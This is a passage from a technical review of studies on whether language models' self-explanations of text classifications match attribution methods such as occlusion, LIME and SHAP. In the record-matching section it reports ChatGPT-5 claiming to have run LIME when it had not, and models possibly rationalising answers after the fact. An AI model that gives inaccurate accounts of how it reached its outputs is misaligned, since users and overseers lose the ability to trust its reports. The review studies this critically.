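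McMillan and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by changing concepts in a question and checking whether those that affected the answer were the ones the explanation treated as important. The correlation was 0.17 for GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned first and 0.06 when it answered first. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.29 when the model reasoned first and 0.42 when it answered first. All four 90% confidence intervals are more than 0.5 wide, so these results don't show which order gives more faithful explanations.

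### One model, two classifiers

The instructions are part of the function that an attribution method explains, so a new prompt can change the attribution scores as well as the self-explanation. Under its original prompt, the invented review scores 0.94 with both "moving" and "wonderful", 0.90 with "moving" alone and 0.92 with "wonderful" alone. Occlusion ranks "wonderful" first because deleting it lowers the score by 0.04, while deleting "moving" lowers it by 0.02. Suppose a second prompt changes only the score with "wonderful" alone, to 0.88. Deleting "moving" then lowers the score by 0.06, more than the 0.04 for "wonderful", so occlusion ranks "moving" first.

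If the model gives "wonderful" 0.9 and "moving" 0.8 under both prompts, its ranking matches occlusion's under the first prompt but not under the second, because occlusion's ranking has reversed. Researchers therefore need to run occlusion and LIME under the prompt that produced the self-explanation. To see what a new prompt has changed, they can compare the self-explanations from the two prompts, and then the occlusion scores from the two prompts.

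When the label comes before the explanation, researchers can meet this requirement by using two messages. The first asks only for the label, and the second asks for the explanation after the model has answered. The second message cannot affect the label, so occlusion needs only the first, and the researcher can reword the second freely. Randl and colleagues asked for explanations in this way, as did Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. Huang and colleagues put everything into one message to keep the conversations short. They could not meet the requirement for top-k lists and write that there is no way around the problem, but that is true only of explain-then-predict.

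Other researchers ask for the explanation in a separate conversation. This also keeps the classifier fixed, but it weakens the link between the explanation and the decision. Fayyaz and colleagues gave the model a pair of sentences with its label and asked for the words most relevant to understanding how the sentences relate. They computed the gradients under the classification prompt, which has different instructions. The model's list therefore concerns the label it was shown, and the request would have been the same if another model had chosen that label. In Madsen and colleagues' sentiment examples, the request for important words doesn't mention the model's label.

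### A score for every word or a short list

Huang and colleagues worried that their full-score format, a Python list, was so unnatural that it might make the scores less faithful. ChatGPT also sometimes left words out of the list, such as the last "you" in a review ending "You experience it as you watch". So they also tried top-k prompts, which are closer to how ChatGPT explains itself unprompted.

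The printed rule sets k, the number of words to list, to either 1 or a fifth of the review's length (rounded down), whichever is smaller, so k can never exceed 1. But ChatGPT listed three words for that 19-token review, and a fifth of 19, rounded down, is 3. Huang and colleagues almost certainly meant the larger of the two.

To test the lists, they removed all k words at once, or kept only those words. For the other explanations they used the k highest-scoring words:

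| Prompt order and explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower) | Label changed (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-then-predict: occlusion | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Explain-then-predict: LIME | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Explain-then-predict: full-score self-explanation | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Explain-then-predict: top-k list | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Predict-then-explain: occlusion | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
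| Predict-then-explain: LIME | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Predict-then-explain: full-score self-explanation | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Predict-then-explain: top-k list | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The top-k lists did slightly better than the top words from the full scores. Sufficiency improved by 0.05 in both orders, and removing the listed words changed two more labels out of 100. Comprehensiveness hardly differed. Occlusion is not guaranteed to do better here, because it measures the effect of one word at a time.

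Part of the small gain may come from how the researchers chose words from the full scores. They broke ties at random, which a ready-made list doesn't require. They also describe taking the words with the highest scores, which on ChatGPT's scale are the positive words. For the negative review about the coma, where k is 4, this method would remove "good", "sign" and two of the three tokens tied for third place, but leave in "coma" and "never", which have negative scores. Unless Huang and colleagues reversed the scale for negative reviews, which they don't mention, this put the full scores at a disadvantage.

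It is also unclear which classifier they tested. They say it was the model under the full-score prompt, but they report the results under accuracies of 80% and 83%, which belong to the top-k prompts. If the tests used the top-k prompts, the top-k list had an advantage because it came from the classifier being tested, while the full scores came from a different one.

### How many words to ask for

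Fayyaz and colleagues compared prompts that let the model decide how many words to list with prompts that specified the number. They measured how well each list matched the human rationale, using F1. These are the results before fine-tuning, with the free-length list first in each cell and the fixed-length list second:

| Model | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.36, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.38, 0.44 |
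| Llama 2 7B | 0.39, 0.46 | 0.15, 0.21 | 0.33, 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38, 0.43 | 0.24, 0.29 | 0.47, 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.23, 0.34 | 0.43, 0.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.53, 0.61 |

Telling the model how many words to list raised F1 in all 15 cases, by 0.08 on average. But the prompt gave the number of words that annotators had marked, which revealed part of the answer. Suppose annotators marked four words and a model lists eight, including those four. Its F1 is 0.67. If the prompt asks for four words and the model lists the four that annotators marked, its F1 is 1, though its ranking of the words may not have changed.

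The choice of prompt determined whether the models' own word lists scored above or below gradient×input. On MedicalBios, Llama 2's lists had an F1 of 0.33 when the prompt left the length open and 0.50 when it set the number of words, compared with 0.38 for gradient×input. The ranking also reversed for Mistral. The fixed-length comparison is fairer because the attribution methods were always given the annotators' word count, but it still measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

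The length of the list also affects removal tests. Doi and colleagues asked two sizes of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, which words had determined the sentiment of short social media posts. When they asked for one word, masking it changed 12% of the smaller model's labels and 14% of the larger model's. When they allowed any number of words, the figures rose to 22% and 23%. Longer lists mask more of the text, so the rise doesn't show that the models chose better words. Masking only the word with the highest occlusion score changed more labels than either kind of list, 34% and 30%, though this was measured on a separate set of 1,000 posts.

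### Examples in the prompt

Huang and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT's scores less round with *few-shot prompting*, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model what they wanted. They scored words in several reviews by intuition, using finely graded values such as 0.825 for "great" and −0.859 for "lackluster", and then gave ChatGPT a new review.

The new scores had three decimals but were still coarse. In the exchange that Huang and colleagues print, ChatGPT used only eight different values to score 25 tokens, and 15 of the tokens got 0.033. These included "of" and "the" but also "absolute" and "top", from a phrase about comics at the top of their game. About 36% of token pairs were tied, compared with 33% for the review beginning "Offers that rare combination", which ChatGPT scored without few-shot prompting. The extra decimals would therefore not make a rank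 correlation with LIME more informative.

ChatGPT also copied scores from the example in the prompt. It gave "great" exactly 0.825, as in the example, and Huang and colleagues report that it tended to reuse the example's score for "the". A copied score reflects the researchers' intuition about a word in another review, so its agreement with an attribution method would partly measure how good that intuition was. Huang and colleagues went back to prompts without examples. Madsen and colleagues avoided examples from the start, because good ones would have to be true explanations of the model's behaviour, which people can't supply.

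Adding examples to the prompt has no consistent effect on the faithfulness of free-text explanations either. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-4.1-mini's score on McMillan and colleagues' faithfulness measure fell from 0.61 with no examples to 0.49 with ten, while Llama 3 8B's rose from 0.66 to 0.68. There were only 20 questions and the confidence intervals were about 0.6 wide, so either change could be noise.

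### Small changes of wording

Madsen and colleagues worded the question in three ways, asking for the sentiment of a paragraph, what "you" would classify it as, or what a human would classify it as. They also varied the term for hidden words, using either REDACTED or REMOVED. They ran every version on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with film reviews and three other tasks. Accuracy and the share of explanations that passed the removal test barely changed.

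A word list can stay stable when the prompt changes. In one of their printed examples, a reviewer calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and "the worst film I have seen in a long time". Llama 2 listed "awful" and "worst" under all six versions of the request, and only the layout of the list changed.

The result was very different when Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 to hide the most important words itself. With the neutral wording, it hid three words: "aKelly" (a typo in the review), "America" and "Irish". When the request mentioned "you" or "a human", it hid seven, nearly all names and nationalities. It left "awful" and "worst" in place each time. For this review, the answer depended far more on whether Llama 2 had to list or hide the words than on whose judgement the prompt asked about.

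This example also shows that the average pass rate can stay stable even when the explanations change. Hiding three words and hiding seven both left the label negative, so both explanations failed the test and the pass rate stayed the same. Madsen and colleagues compared pass rates across prompts, but to find out whether the explanations were stable, researchers would have to compare the words a model chose for the same text under each prompt.

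AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the explanation in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, a study of financial tables. They asked four open models whether each column in a table, such as a company's debt, had a positive, neutral or negative effect on a prediction. They compared the answers with SHAP values computed under a separate classification prompt that never changed, so any difference in agreement must come from the self-explanations.

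Adding a request for a brief explanation raised the number of matches from 69 to 78 out of 188. AlMarri and colleagues call the improvement moderate but consistent, though it is consistent only in the average for each model. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, matches rose in seven, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Mistral's matches, for example, rose from 3 to 7 out of 12 on loan data but fell from 7 to 4 out of 20 on bankruptcies. The models gave the explanation after their answer, so writing it cannot have helped them answer. The change in matches came from either the altered instructions or random variation in the output.

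Sensitivity to wording also affects removal tests, because deleting a word changes the text as well as its meaning. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that tests of faithfulness rarely measure this sensitivity separately. If deleting a model's top-ranked word changed 7% of labels, but adding a space somewhere in the review also changed 7%, the result would be no evidence that the word mattered.

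### Models that reason before they answer

Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the two prompt orders less distinct. Even if the label comes before the word scores in the final answer, the model may already have discussed particular words in its reasoning, and that can influence the label. Asking for the explanation in a second message still helps, because by then the model has finished its reasoning and given its label.

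*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested free-text explanations from recent models, including the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Other models read each explanation and predicted how the model that wrote it would behave on similar inputs. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. The conclusions held when the prompts varied and when reasoning traces replaced the explanations written for users. Stronger reasoning brought only limited gains. These results concern whether explanations help predict behaviour, and an explanation can do that even if the words it mentions change with the prompt.

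## Does the pattern hold for financial tables, record matching and medical text?

No study of financial tables, record matching or medical text has confirmed the pattern from the first ChatGPT study, in which self-explanations disagreed with attribution methods about as much as those methods disagreed with each other. Most results in these areas are less favourable to language models. However, the studies measure different things, and two compare a model's output with scores or cues from another model.

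### Financial tables

Researchers can use a language model to classify a row of a table by writing the row into a prompt as a list of named features, such as annual income and interest rate. As in the ChatGPT study, the model writes the probability of an outcome as a number in its answer. SHAP then scores features instead of words.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to estimate the probability of repayment for individual loans from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender. They computed SHAP values for 250 loans and asked each model whether a given feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

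They report this comparison for only two of the 21 features. One is the ratio of debt to income, which all three models labelled as negative for repayment. The SHAP values mostly agreed, but for Gemma 2 high ratios raised the predicted probability of repayment. The other is the lender's sub-grade, which runs from A1 for the safest loans to G5 for the riskiest. For sub-grade, the answers matched the SHAP values for all three models. Both features have an obvious effect on repayment, so these results don't show how often the models' answers match SHAP in general.

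The same group's *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, from December 2025, gives a percentage. It covers 47 numerical features in three tables, which describe 7,027 Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, 79,206 loan applications and 23,001 holders of Hong Kong securities licences. For each feature, AlMarri and colleagues correlated its values with its SHAP values across 250 rows. They counted its effect as positive if Pearson's r was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral in between. These are the percentages of features for which a model's answer matched:

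| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loan repayment (12) | Licence expiry (15) | Average | Average without a written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 65% | 67% | 40% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | 58% | 53% | 47% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 58% | 33% | 37% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 25% | 33% | 29% | 25% |

The paper gives a chance level of 33% for picking at random among three answers. With a written explanation, the four models together matched 41% of the time. But a model with no knowledge of its own behaviour could do better than 33% just by avoiding one of the answers. For example, if SHAP classes a fifth of the features as neutral, a model that never answers "neutral" and picks at random between the other two will match on 40% of the features. AlMarri and colleagues recommend reporting Cohen's κ, which corrects for this, but they give only percentages.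 Gemma's 57% is harder to explain by guessing, while Qwen did no better than chance.

Some of the mismatches may come from the wording of the prompt's question, "What impact do you think this feature will have on the classification task?" A model could reasonably answer "positive" for any feature that helps with the task, whichever way it pushes the prediction. In two plotted examples, Qwen and Mistral labeled their most important bankruptcy feature positive, although its SHAP values fell steeply as the feature rose. The researchers attribute such errors to associations with words in the feature names, such as "profit" or "liabilities", and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes, but misreading the question could produce the same errors. The prompt also contains no row of data and no prediction, so the answer describes a general expectation about the feature rather than explaining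 a particular decision.

The SHAP side of the comparison also has problems. A correlation only detects a steady rise or fall. If a model gives low probabilities to companies with either very low or very high values of some ratio, r can be close to zero, and a feature with a large effect counts as neutral. With 250 rows, a feature with no true correlation also gets an r outside ±0.1 about 11% of the time. The SHAP values come from only four random orders of the features, although computing them for all the models and tables still took about 1.3 million model calls. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that other settings could change the values, but they did not test any. Without a second attribution method on the same models, there is no way to tell whether 41% is low for this task.

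### Matching records

Companies that merge databases need to know whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. This is called entity resolution. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Seven contain real records of products, beers and restaurants. The researchers generated the other three so that the models could not have seen them in training. Two of these describe fictional books and car parts, and the third is a stress test with 105 text fields per record.

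The models judged whether two records matched and scored the importance of each field or, in a separate version, each word. The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt only describes the task and the explanation. The example-based prompt adds ten solved pairs with explanations, and the chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers did not specify how to calculate the scores in any of the prompts, because they wanted to test the explanations models give on their own rather than their ability to follow a procedure.

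To measure stability, Teofili and colleagues compared how each model ranked the fields of the same pair under different prompts. These are the average values of Kendall's τ:

| Prompts compared | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot and chain-of-thought | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Zero-shot and example-based | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Chain-of-thought and example-based | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

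Low stability limits how closely self-explanations can match an attribution method. Suppose the method ranks the fields identically under the zero-shot and example-based prompts. Whenever Claude's two rankings put a pair of fields in opposite orders, one of them must disagree with the method. Since the τ between Claude's rankings is 0.31, their average τ with the method can be at most 0.66, assuming no ties. The prompt is part of the classifier, so some of the instability may reflect real changes in how the model matches records, but the paper doesn't compare attribution scores across prompts.

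### Faithfulness and cost

Teofili and colleagues compared the self-explanations with two attribution methods built for record matching. Lemon is a version of LIME that masks or replaces features of the two records. Given two records, A and B, Certa looks for a third record that gets the opposite answer when paired with B. It copies fields from the third record into A until the model's answer flips, then repeats the process with other records. A field's score is the share of flips in which Certa had changed that field.

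Their removal test deletes between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the F1 of the model's matches at each step. The faithfulness score is the area under that curve, so lower is better. These are the averages over the ten datasets when the explanations score whole fields:

| Explanation | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation, zero-shot | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
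| Self-explanation, chain-of-thought | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Self-explanation, example-based | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Lemon | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Certa | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Both attribution methods beat every self-explanation by statistically significant margins. In the ChatGPT study, by contrast, self-explanations performed about as well as occlusion and LIME. The gap between the attribution methods and the self-explanations is too large to come from a few odd results. Without one outlier, a score of 0.90 on restaurants, Llama's chain-of-thought average would fall from 0.32 to 0.25, which is still nearly three times Lemon's score.

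The scores for single words are less certain because some of the published numbers repeat. For Lemon, Certa and their hybrid versions, all 40 of Llama's word-level results are identical to its field-level results, and all 40 of ChatGPT-5's are identical to Claude's field-level results. This looks like a copying error. Claude's word-level results don't have this problem, and they show the same gap, with 0.13 to 0.19 for self-explanations, 0.06 for Lemon and 0.03 for Certa.

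Self-explanations also ranked fields differently depending on whether the model scored whole fields or individual words. When the researchers averaged the word scores within each field, the resulting ranking barely agreed with the model's direct ranking of fields, with an average τ between 0.02 and 0.09. Certa was more consistent, but its τ was still only 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude.

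Claude's self-explanations scored much better on correct matches than on incorrect ones, by 0.47 with the zero-shot prompt and 0.48 with chain-of-thought. Teofili and colleagues suggest that the models may be rationalising their answers after the fact. But the result is hard to interpret if the test compares answers with the true labels, as its use of F1 implies. Deleting the field that caused a mistake may correct the mistake, which would raise F1 and make an accurate explanation look unfaithful.

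Certa and Lemon cost far more than self-explanations, especially for scoring single words.

### Asking the models how they scored

Teofili and colleagues also continued some of the conversations and asked each model for the exact procedure behind its scores. They collected 20 answers per model, half about fictional books and half about car parts.

Claude's explanations gave the same rule every time. Fields that differed between the records got positive scores, fields that matched got negative ones, and the size of the score depended on how well the field usually distinguishes such items. The explanations compared this rule to LIME but stated that Claude had not run LIME. ChatGPT-5's answers usually claimed that it had run LIME and gave LIME's formulas for the weights and the linear model, but several answers called the scores "illustrative placeholders" or attributed them to a rule of thumb.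 Llama's explanations changed from record to record and included word similarity, overlapping tokens, a version of SHAP and a default of zero for everything.

None of the models had run an attribution algorithm. The researchers see this as a root cause of the low faithfulness, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model could correctly report which field mattered without running LIME. The models' descriptions of how they scored the fields are also self-explanations, so they may be wrong too. Claude's is specific enough to check by counting how often differing fields got positive scores and matching fields got negative ones. If Claude did follow that rule, its scores reflect how the records differ, and they match each field's effect on its answer only when Claude relies on the same differences to answer.

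### Using self-explanations to guide perturbation

The hybrid method, Ellmer, uses self-explanations to decide which features are worth testing:

1. Ask the model for scores under all three prompts and take the top k features from each answer. For fields, k is half of them, and for words it is five.
2. Keep the k features that appear most often across the three lists.
3. If their scores add up to less than 0.5, increase k until they reach it or until the list includes every feature.
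4. Run Certa or Lemon, changing only the features on the list.

With Certa, the hybrid scored 0.03 for ChatGPT-5, 0.06 for Llama and 0.05 for Claude on whole fields, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for Certa alone. With Lemon, it scored 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 for Lemon alone. Teofili and colleagues report a saving of up to a factor of ten in their abstract, but 10 to 100 times fewer tokens in their results.

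For the hybrid to work this well, the self-explanations must have usually included the fields that mattered most. They seem to contain useful information about which features to test, even though their rankings do poorly in the removal test. The paper doesn't compare them with random lists, so it's harder to say how useful they are. A random half of the fields would include any given field half the time, and step 3 can make the list longer. Picking five words from a long record is a stricter test. On Claude, the hybrid with Certa scored 0.05 for single words, close to Certa's 0.03 and well below the 0.13 of Claude's best self-explanations.

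### GPT-4o explaining another model's decisions

In the medical study, *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain the decisions of BioLinkBERT, a smaller transformer for biomedical text. They had fine-tuned BioLinkBERT to judge whether a clinical study was methodologically rigorous. GPT-4o's scores therefore show how well a language model can work out another model's reasons from experiments on that model, not how well it can explain its own decisions.

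The researchers selected 200 studies, spread evenly over BioLinkBERT's predicted probabilities so that hard cases were common. GPT-4o could call a function that masked chosen tokens and returned BioLinkBERT's new prediction. It first masked each token individually, then tried 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten further rounds. It then scored the tokens in batches of 20, with all the earlier results in the prompt. One version of the prompt included the tokens and the criteria for rigour, while the other identified tokens only by their position.

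These are the correlations over all 80,901 tokens:

| Pair | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.275 | 0.192 |
| SHAP and GPT-4o, positions only | −0.031 | 0.061 | 0.041 |
| SHAP and GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients and GPT-4o, positions only | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| Integrated gradients and GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
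| The two versions of GPT-4o | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.071 |

Here the language model agrees with the attribution methods far less than the methods agree with each other, and they agree only moderately. Agreement between methods was also limited in Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues' tests on medical abstracts, where the closest pair, SHAP and LIME, had an average Jaccard index of 0.31, or about nine shared tokens out of each method's top 20.

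GPT-4o also did badly in a removal test. The test masks tokens with positive scores and tokens with negative scores separately and averages how far the prediction moves in the expected direction. SHAP scored 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225, but the two versions of GPT-4o scored 0.025 and 0.029. Masking the tokens that GPT-4o scored as negative tended to move the prediction the wrong way. Reversing the sign of every GPT-4o score made the overall result worse, so swapped signs alone don't explain its low scores.

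GPT-4o failed even though it had enough data. It had tested several hundred altered copies of a typical text, while SHAP needed only 86 for a text of 512 tokens. In nearly every case, both versions defined importance as the change in predicted probability after masking. GPT-4o had that change for each individual token from the first round, so it could have copied those numbers to produce occlusion scores. If both versions had done this correctly, their scores would have agreed almost perfectly. The correlation was only 0.083, which suggests that GPT-4o failed to carry the numbers over correctly when it turned a long list of results into scores.

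Zhou and colleagues did not include occlusion in the comparison, although they had the predictions needed to calculate it. Including it would have separated GPT-4o's errors in handling the numbers from any real difference between occlusion and SHAP. They note that the result depends on their prompts, which gave no solved examples. GPT-4o was the slowest of the methods and cost about $1 per text.

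### Explanations and the words that predict a label

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, a paper revised in 2026, studied free-text explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It classified 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news articles and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. Patil then trained two kinds of linear classifier on the same datasets. In a linear classifier, each word's contribution is its weight multiplied by a measure of how prominent the word is in the text. Patil took the five words that contributed most to a label and the five that contributed most against it, and checked how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the averages for one of the classifiers, logistic regression:

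| Dataset and DeepSeek-R1's answer | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions, correct | 52% | 12% |
| Short descriptions, wrong | 30% | 21% |
| News, correct | 53% | 15% |
| News, wrong | 47% | 25% |
| Film reviews, correct | 28% | 13% |
| Film reviews, wrong | 21% | 20% |

On all three datasets, explanations of correct answers mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of incorrect answers. The pattern was the same with the other classifier. Patil states that this measures how well the explanations agree with outside evidence, not how faithful they are to DeepSeek-R1.

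Part of the pattern may follow from how Patil defines "supporting". In the detailed description of the method, words support or contradict the label that the linear classifier chose. Suppose the linear classifier correctly labels a mixed review negative, but DeepSeek-R1 labels it positive because of the word "wonderful". An explanation that cites "wonderful" would be faithful, but the word would count as contradicting. Wrong answers would then produce more contradicting words even if every explanation were faithful.

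Patil also removed the linear classifier's words from the news articles to test whether they mattered to DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words and 85.4% without randomly chosen words. Removing the contradicting words raised it to 87.7%. Removing the supporting words had little effect, so an explanation that mentions them may not reflect what DeepSeek-R1 relied on.

### Which results bear on the claim?

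A direct test of the claim of equal disagreement needs a yes in every column of this table:

| Study | Does the model explain its own behaviour? | Measured agreement with an attribution method on that model? | Measured agreement between methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlMarri and colleagues, three tables | Only in general, not for single decisions | Yes, with SHAP | No |
| Teofili and colleagues | Yes | No, only results on the same removal test | No |
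| Zhou and colleagues | No | Yes, with SHAP and integrated gradients | Yes |
| Patil | Yes, in free text | No, with words from separate classifiers | No |

AlMarri and colleagues' results address only half of the claim, because they show how closely models' answers match SHAP but not how closely attribution methods match each other. The record-matching results count against the related finding that self-explanations are as faithful as attribution methods, but they don't test agreement. Zhou and colleagues compare attribution methods with each other, which the other studies don't do, but their results can't support or refute a claim about self-explanations. Patil's results don't bear on the claim either.

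The gap is easiest to fill for record matching, because Teofili and colleagues already have rankings from Certa, Lemon and the models themselves for the same pairs of records. Computing Kendall's τ between Certa and Lemon, and between each of them and the self-explanations, would test the claim directly on three models and ten datasets.

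## Can removing words show which explanation is right?

Removing words can expose a bad explanation, but it often can't show which of two conflicting explanations is right. The result can depend on how many words researchers remove, what they replace them with, and whether the model can still predict the label from the remaining words. Newer tests avoid some of these problems, but they measure other things, such as how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour.

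Removal tests check whether the words an explanation marks as important affect the label. Jacovi and Goldberg call such checks "stress tests". The tests don't require human opinions about which words ought to matter, and they work for wrong labels as well as right ones. Researchers can also apply the same tests to self-explanations and attribution methods.

### Masking the words a model names

Madsen and colleagues designed a removal test that works on any chatbot, because it needs no probabilities or confidence scores. The model lists the words without which it would be impossible to determine a text's sentiment. Software replaces each word with the marker REDACTED, and the same model classifies the masked text in a fresh session, so that the earlier conversation can't influence the new label. The classification prompt, which is the same before and after masking, explains the marker and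 allows the answer "unknown". The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

They also tested redaction, in which the model masks the words itself, and counterfactuals, which pass if the label flips. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks used film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short passages (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and RTE, in which the model judges whether one text implies another.

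No type of explanation was the most faithful across all models and tasks. On film reviews, counterfactuals were most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redaction for the larger Falcon. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful only on RTE and bAbI-1, and its counterfactuals only on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general. They add that a failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a better explanation.

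Even when an explanation passes the check, the model might have answered "unknown" simply because it saw several masks. The main results don't include a comparison with randomly masked words, which would reveal this. The study also tested only self-explanations. To judge between a self-explanation and an attribution method, researchers have to mask the words that each one picks.

### Different removals, different winners

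Doi and colleagues found that masking occlusion's top word changed far more labels than masking the model's own top word. But occlusion selects its top word by masking each word in turn, so they tested the word with almost the same procedure that had selected it.

They then trained both Tulu 2 models to name occlusion's top word. The share of self-explanations that passed rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to about 26% for the larger one. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead made almost no difference. The models may have become better at explaining themselves, or they may have learned which words pass this test. Models trained to name words also got better at rewriting a text to change its label, which supports the first reading. However, replacing one influential word is a good way to change the label, so both skills rely on importance as occlusion measures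 it.

Zhou and Shah, who proved that no method can beat occlusion on two common removal tests, also point out that for any attribution method, someone can construct a test that the method wins. The test could, for example, measure how close an explanation comes to that method's own scores. Winning a test is therefore good evidence only if there are independent reasons to care about what it measures.

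The invented review with "moving", "wonderful" and "brisk" shows how this affects a dispute between two explanations. The full review scores 0.99. Occlusion ranks "brisk" first, then "wonderful" and "moving", while Shapley values rank "wonderful" first, then "moving" and "brisk". Three removal tests give these results:

| Test | Score using occlusion's ranking | Score using the Shapley ranking | Winner |
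|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top word (lower is better) | 0.94 | 0.95 | Occlusion |
| Remove the top two words (lower) | 0.90 | 0.55 | Shapley values |
| Keep only the top word (higher) | 0.55 | 0.92 | Shapley values |

Occlusion does better on the first test only because "moving" and "wonderful" can substitute for each other. Zhou and Shah give a similar example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", and note that comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this weakness because they also remove several words at once. The rankings their search found for those two measures also did well on several other measures, and were competitive in tests where the researchers knew which words mattered. This suggests that the two measures capture something real, at least for the small classifier in that study.

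Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, found similar conflicts on recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. In one task, a model recommended one of 13 financial advisors for a client described by 18 features. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. The model also named the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one factor at a time and counted how often the answer changed, which measures whether the factor was *necessary*. To measure whether it was *sufficient*, they kept it while removing the other changeable information and counted how often the answer stayed the same. These are the rank correlations for the three named factors:

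| Rankings compared | Advisor | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model's order and necessity, average | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Model's order and sufficiency, average | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Necessity and sufficiency, range across models | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.38 to 0.87 |

In the advisor task, the necessity and sufficiency tests agreed with each other no better than the models' own rankings agreed with either. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each ranking has only three factors and each score comes from three trials. Still, a model that ranked the factors perfectly by necessity would usually do poorly on sufficiency.

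The models also left out influential factors. In 58% of the advisor answers, at least one unnamed factor was more necessary than the least necessary of the three named ones. The figure for prompt risk was 26%, but those prompts had only three or four risky passages, so the models could leave out at most one.

### What goes in the gap?

A text with missing words is unlike most of what a model has read, so the model's answer may change because the text is damaged rather than because a particular word is gone. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that altered texts should stay close to what the model normally encounters.

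Madsen and colleagues replace words with a marker instead of deleting them, to preserve the grammar, and they tell the model what the marker means. They got similar results whether they masked the words the model listed as important or had the model redact the text itself. They argue that text the model redacted should be normal input for it, so the similarity suggests that masking the listed words causes no trouble either. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce text that it has rarely read, and both kinds of masked text contain the same marker, so any trouble it causes would affect both.

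*ICE* measures the problem by removing the same words in two ways. It keeps the fifth of the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, then either deletes the rest or replaces them with words from other texts. It counts how often this preserves the prediction better than random selections of the same size do, so an uninformative explanation would win about 50% of the time. For a small Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence implies another, the results were:

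| Explanation | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 86% | 43% |
| Gradients | 84% | 83% |

Deleting words slightly favored attention, while replacing them strongly favored gradients and made attention look worse than guessing. Neither method is clearly better, since deletion leaves broken sentences and replacement can introduce new evidence. *ICE* recommends reporting both results and treating the gap between them as uncertainty. For one Qwen model on the same task, attention won about 77% of the time whether words were deleted or replaced, which is much stronger evidence that it had identified words that matter.

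Comparing with random selections also helps avoid mistaking damage from removing text for faithfulness. In a further experiment, *ICE* removed steps from models' written reasoning. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, the chosen steps beat random ones only 20% of the time, despite an apparently excellent comprehensiveness score of 0.86.

### Models that don't need the missing word

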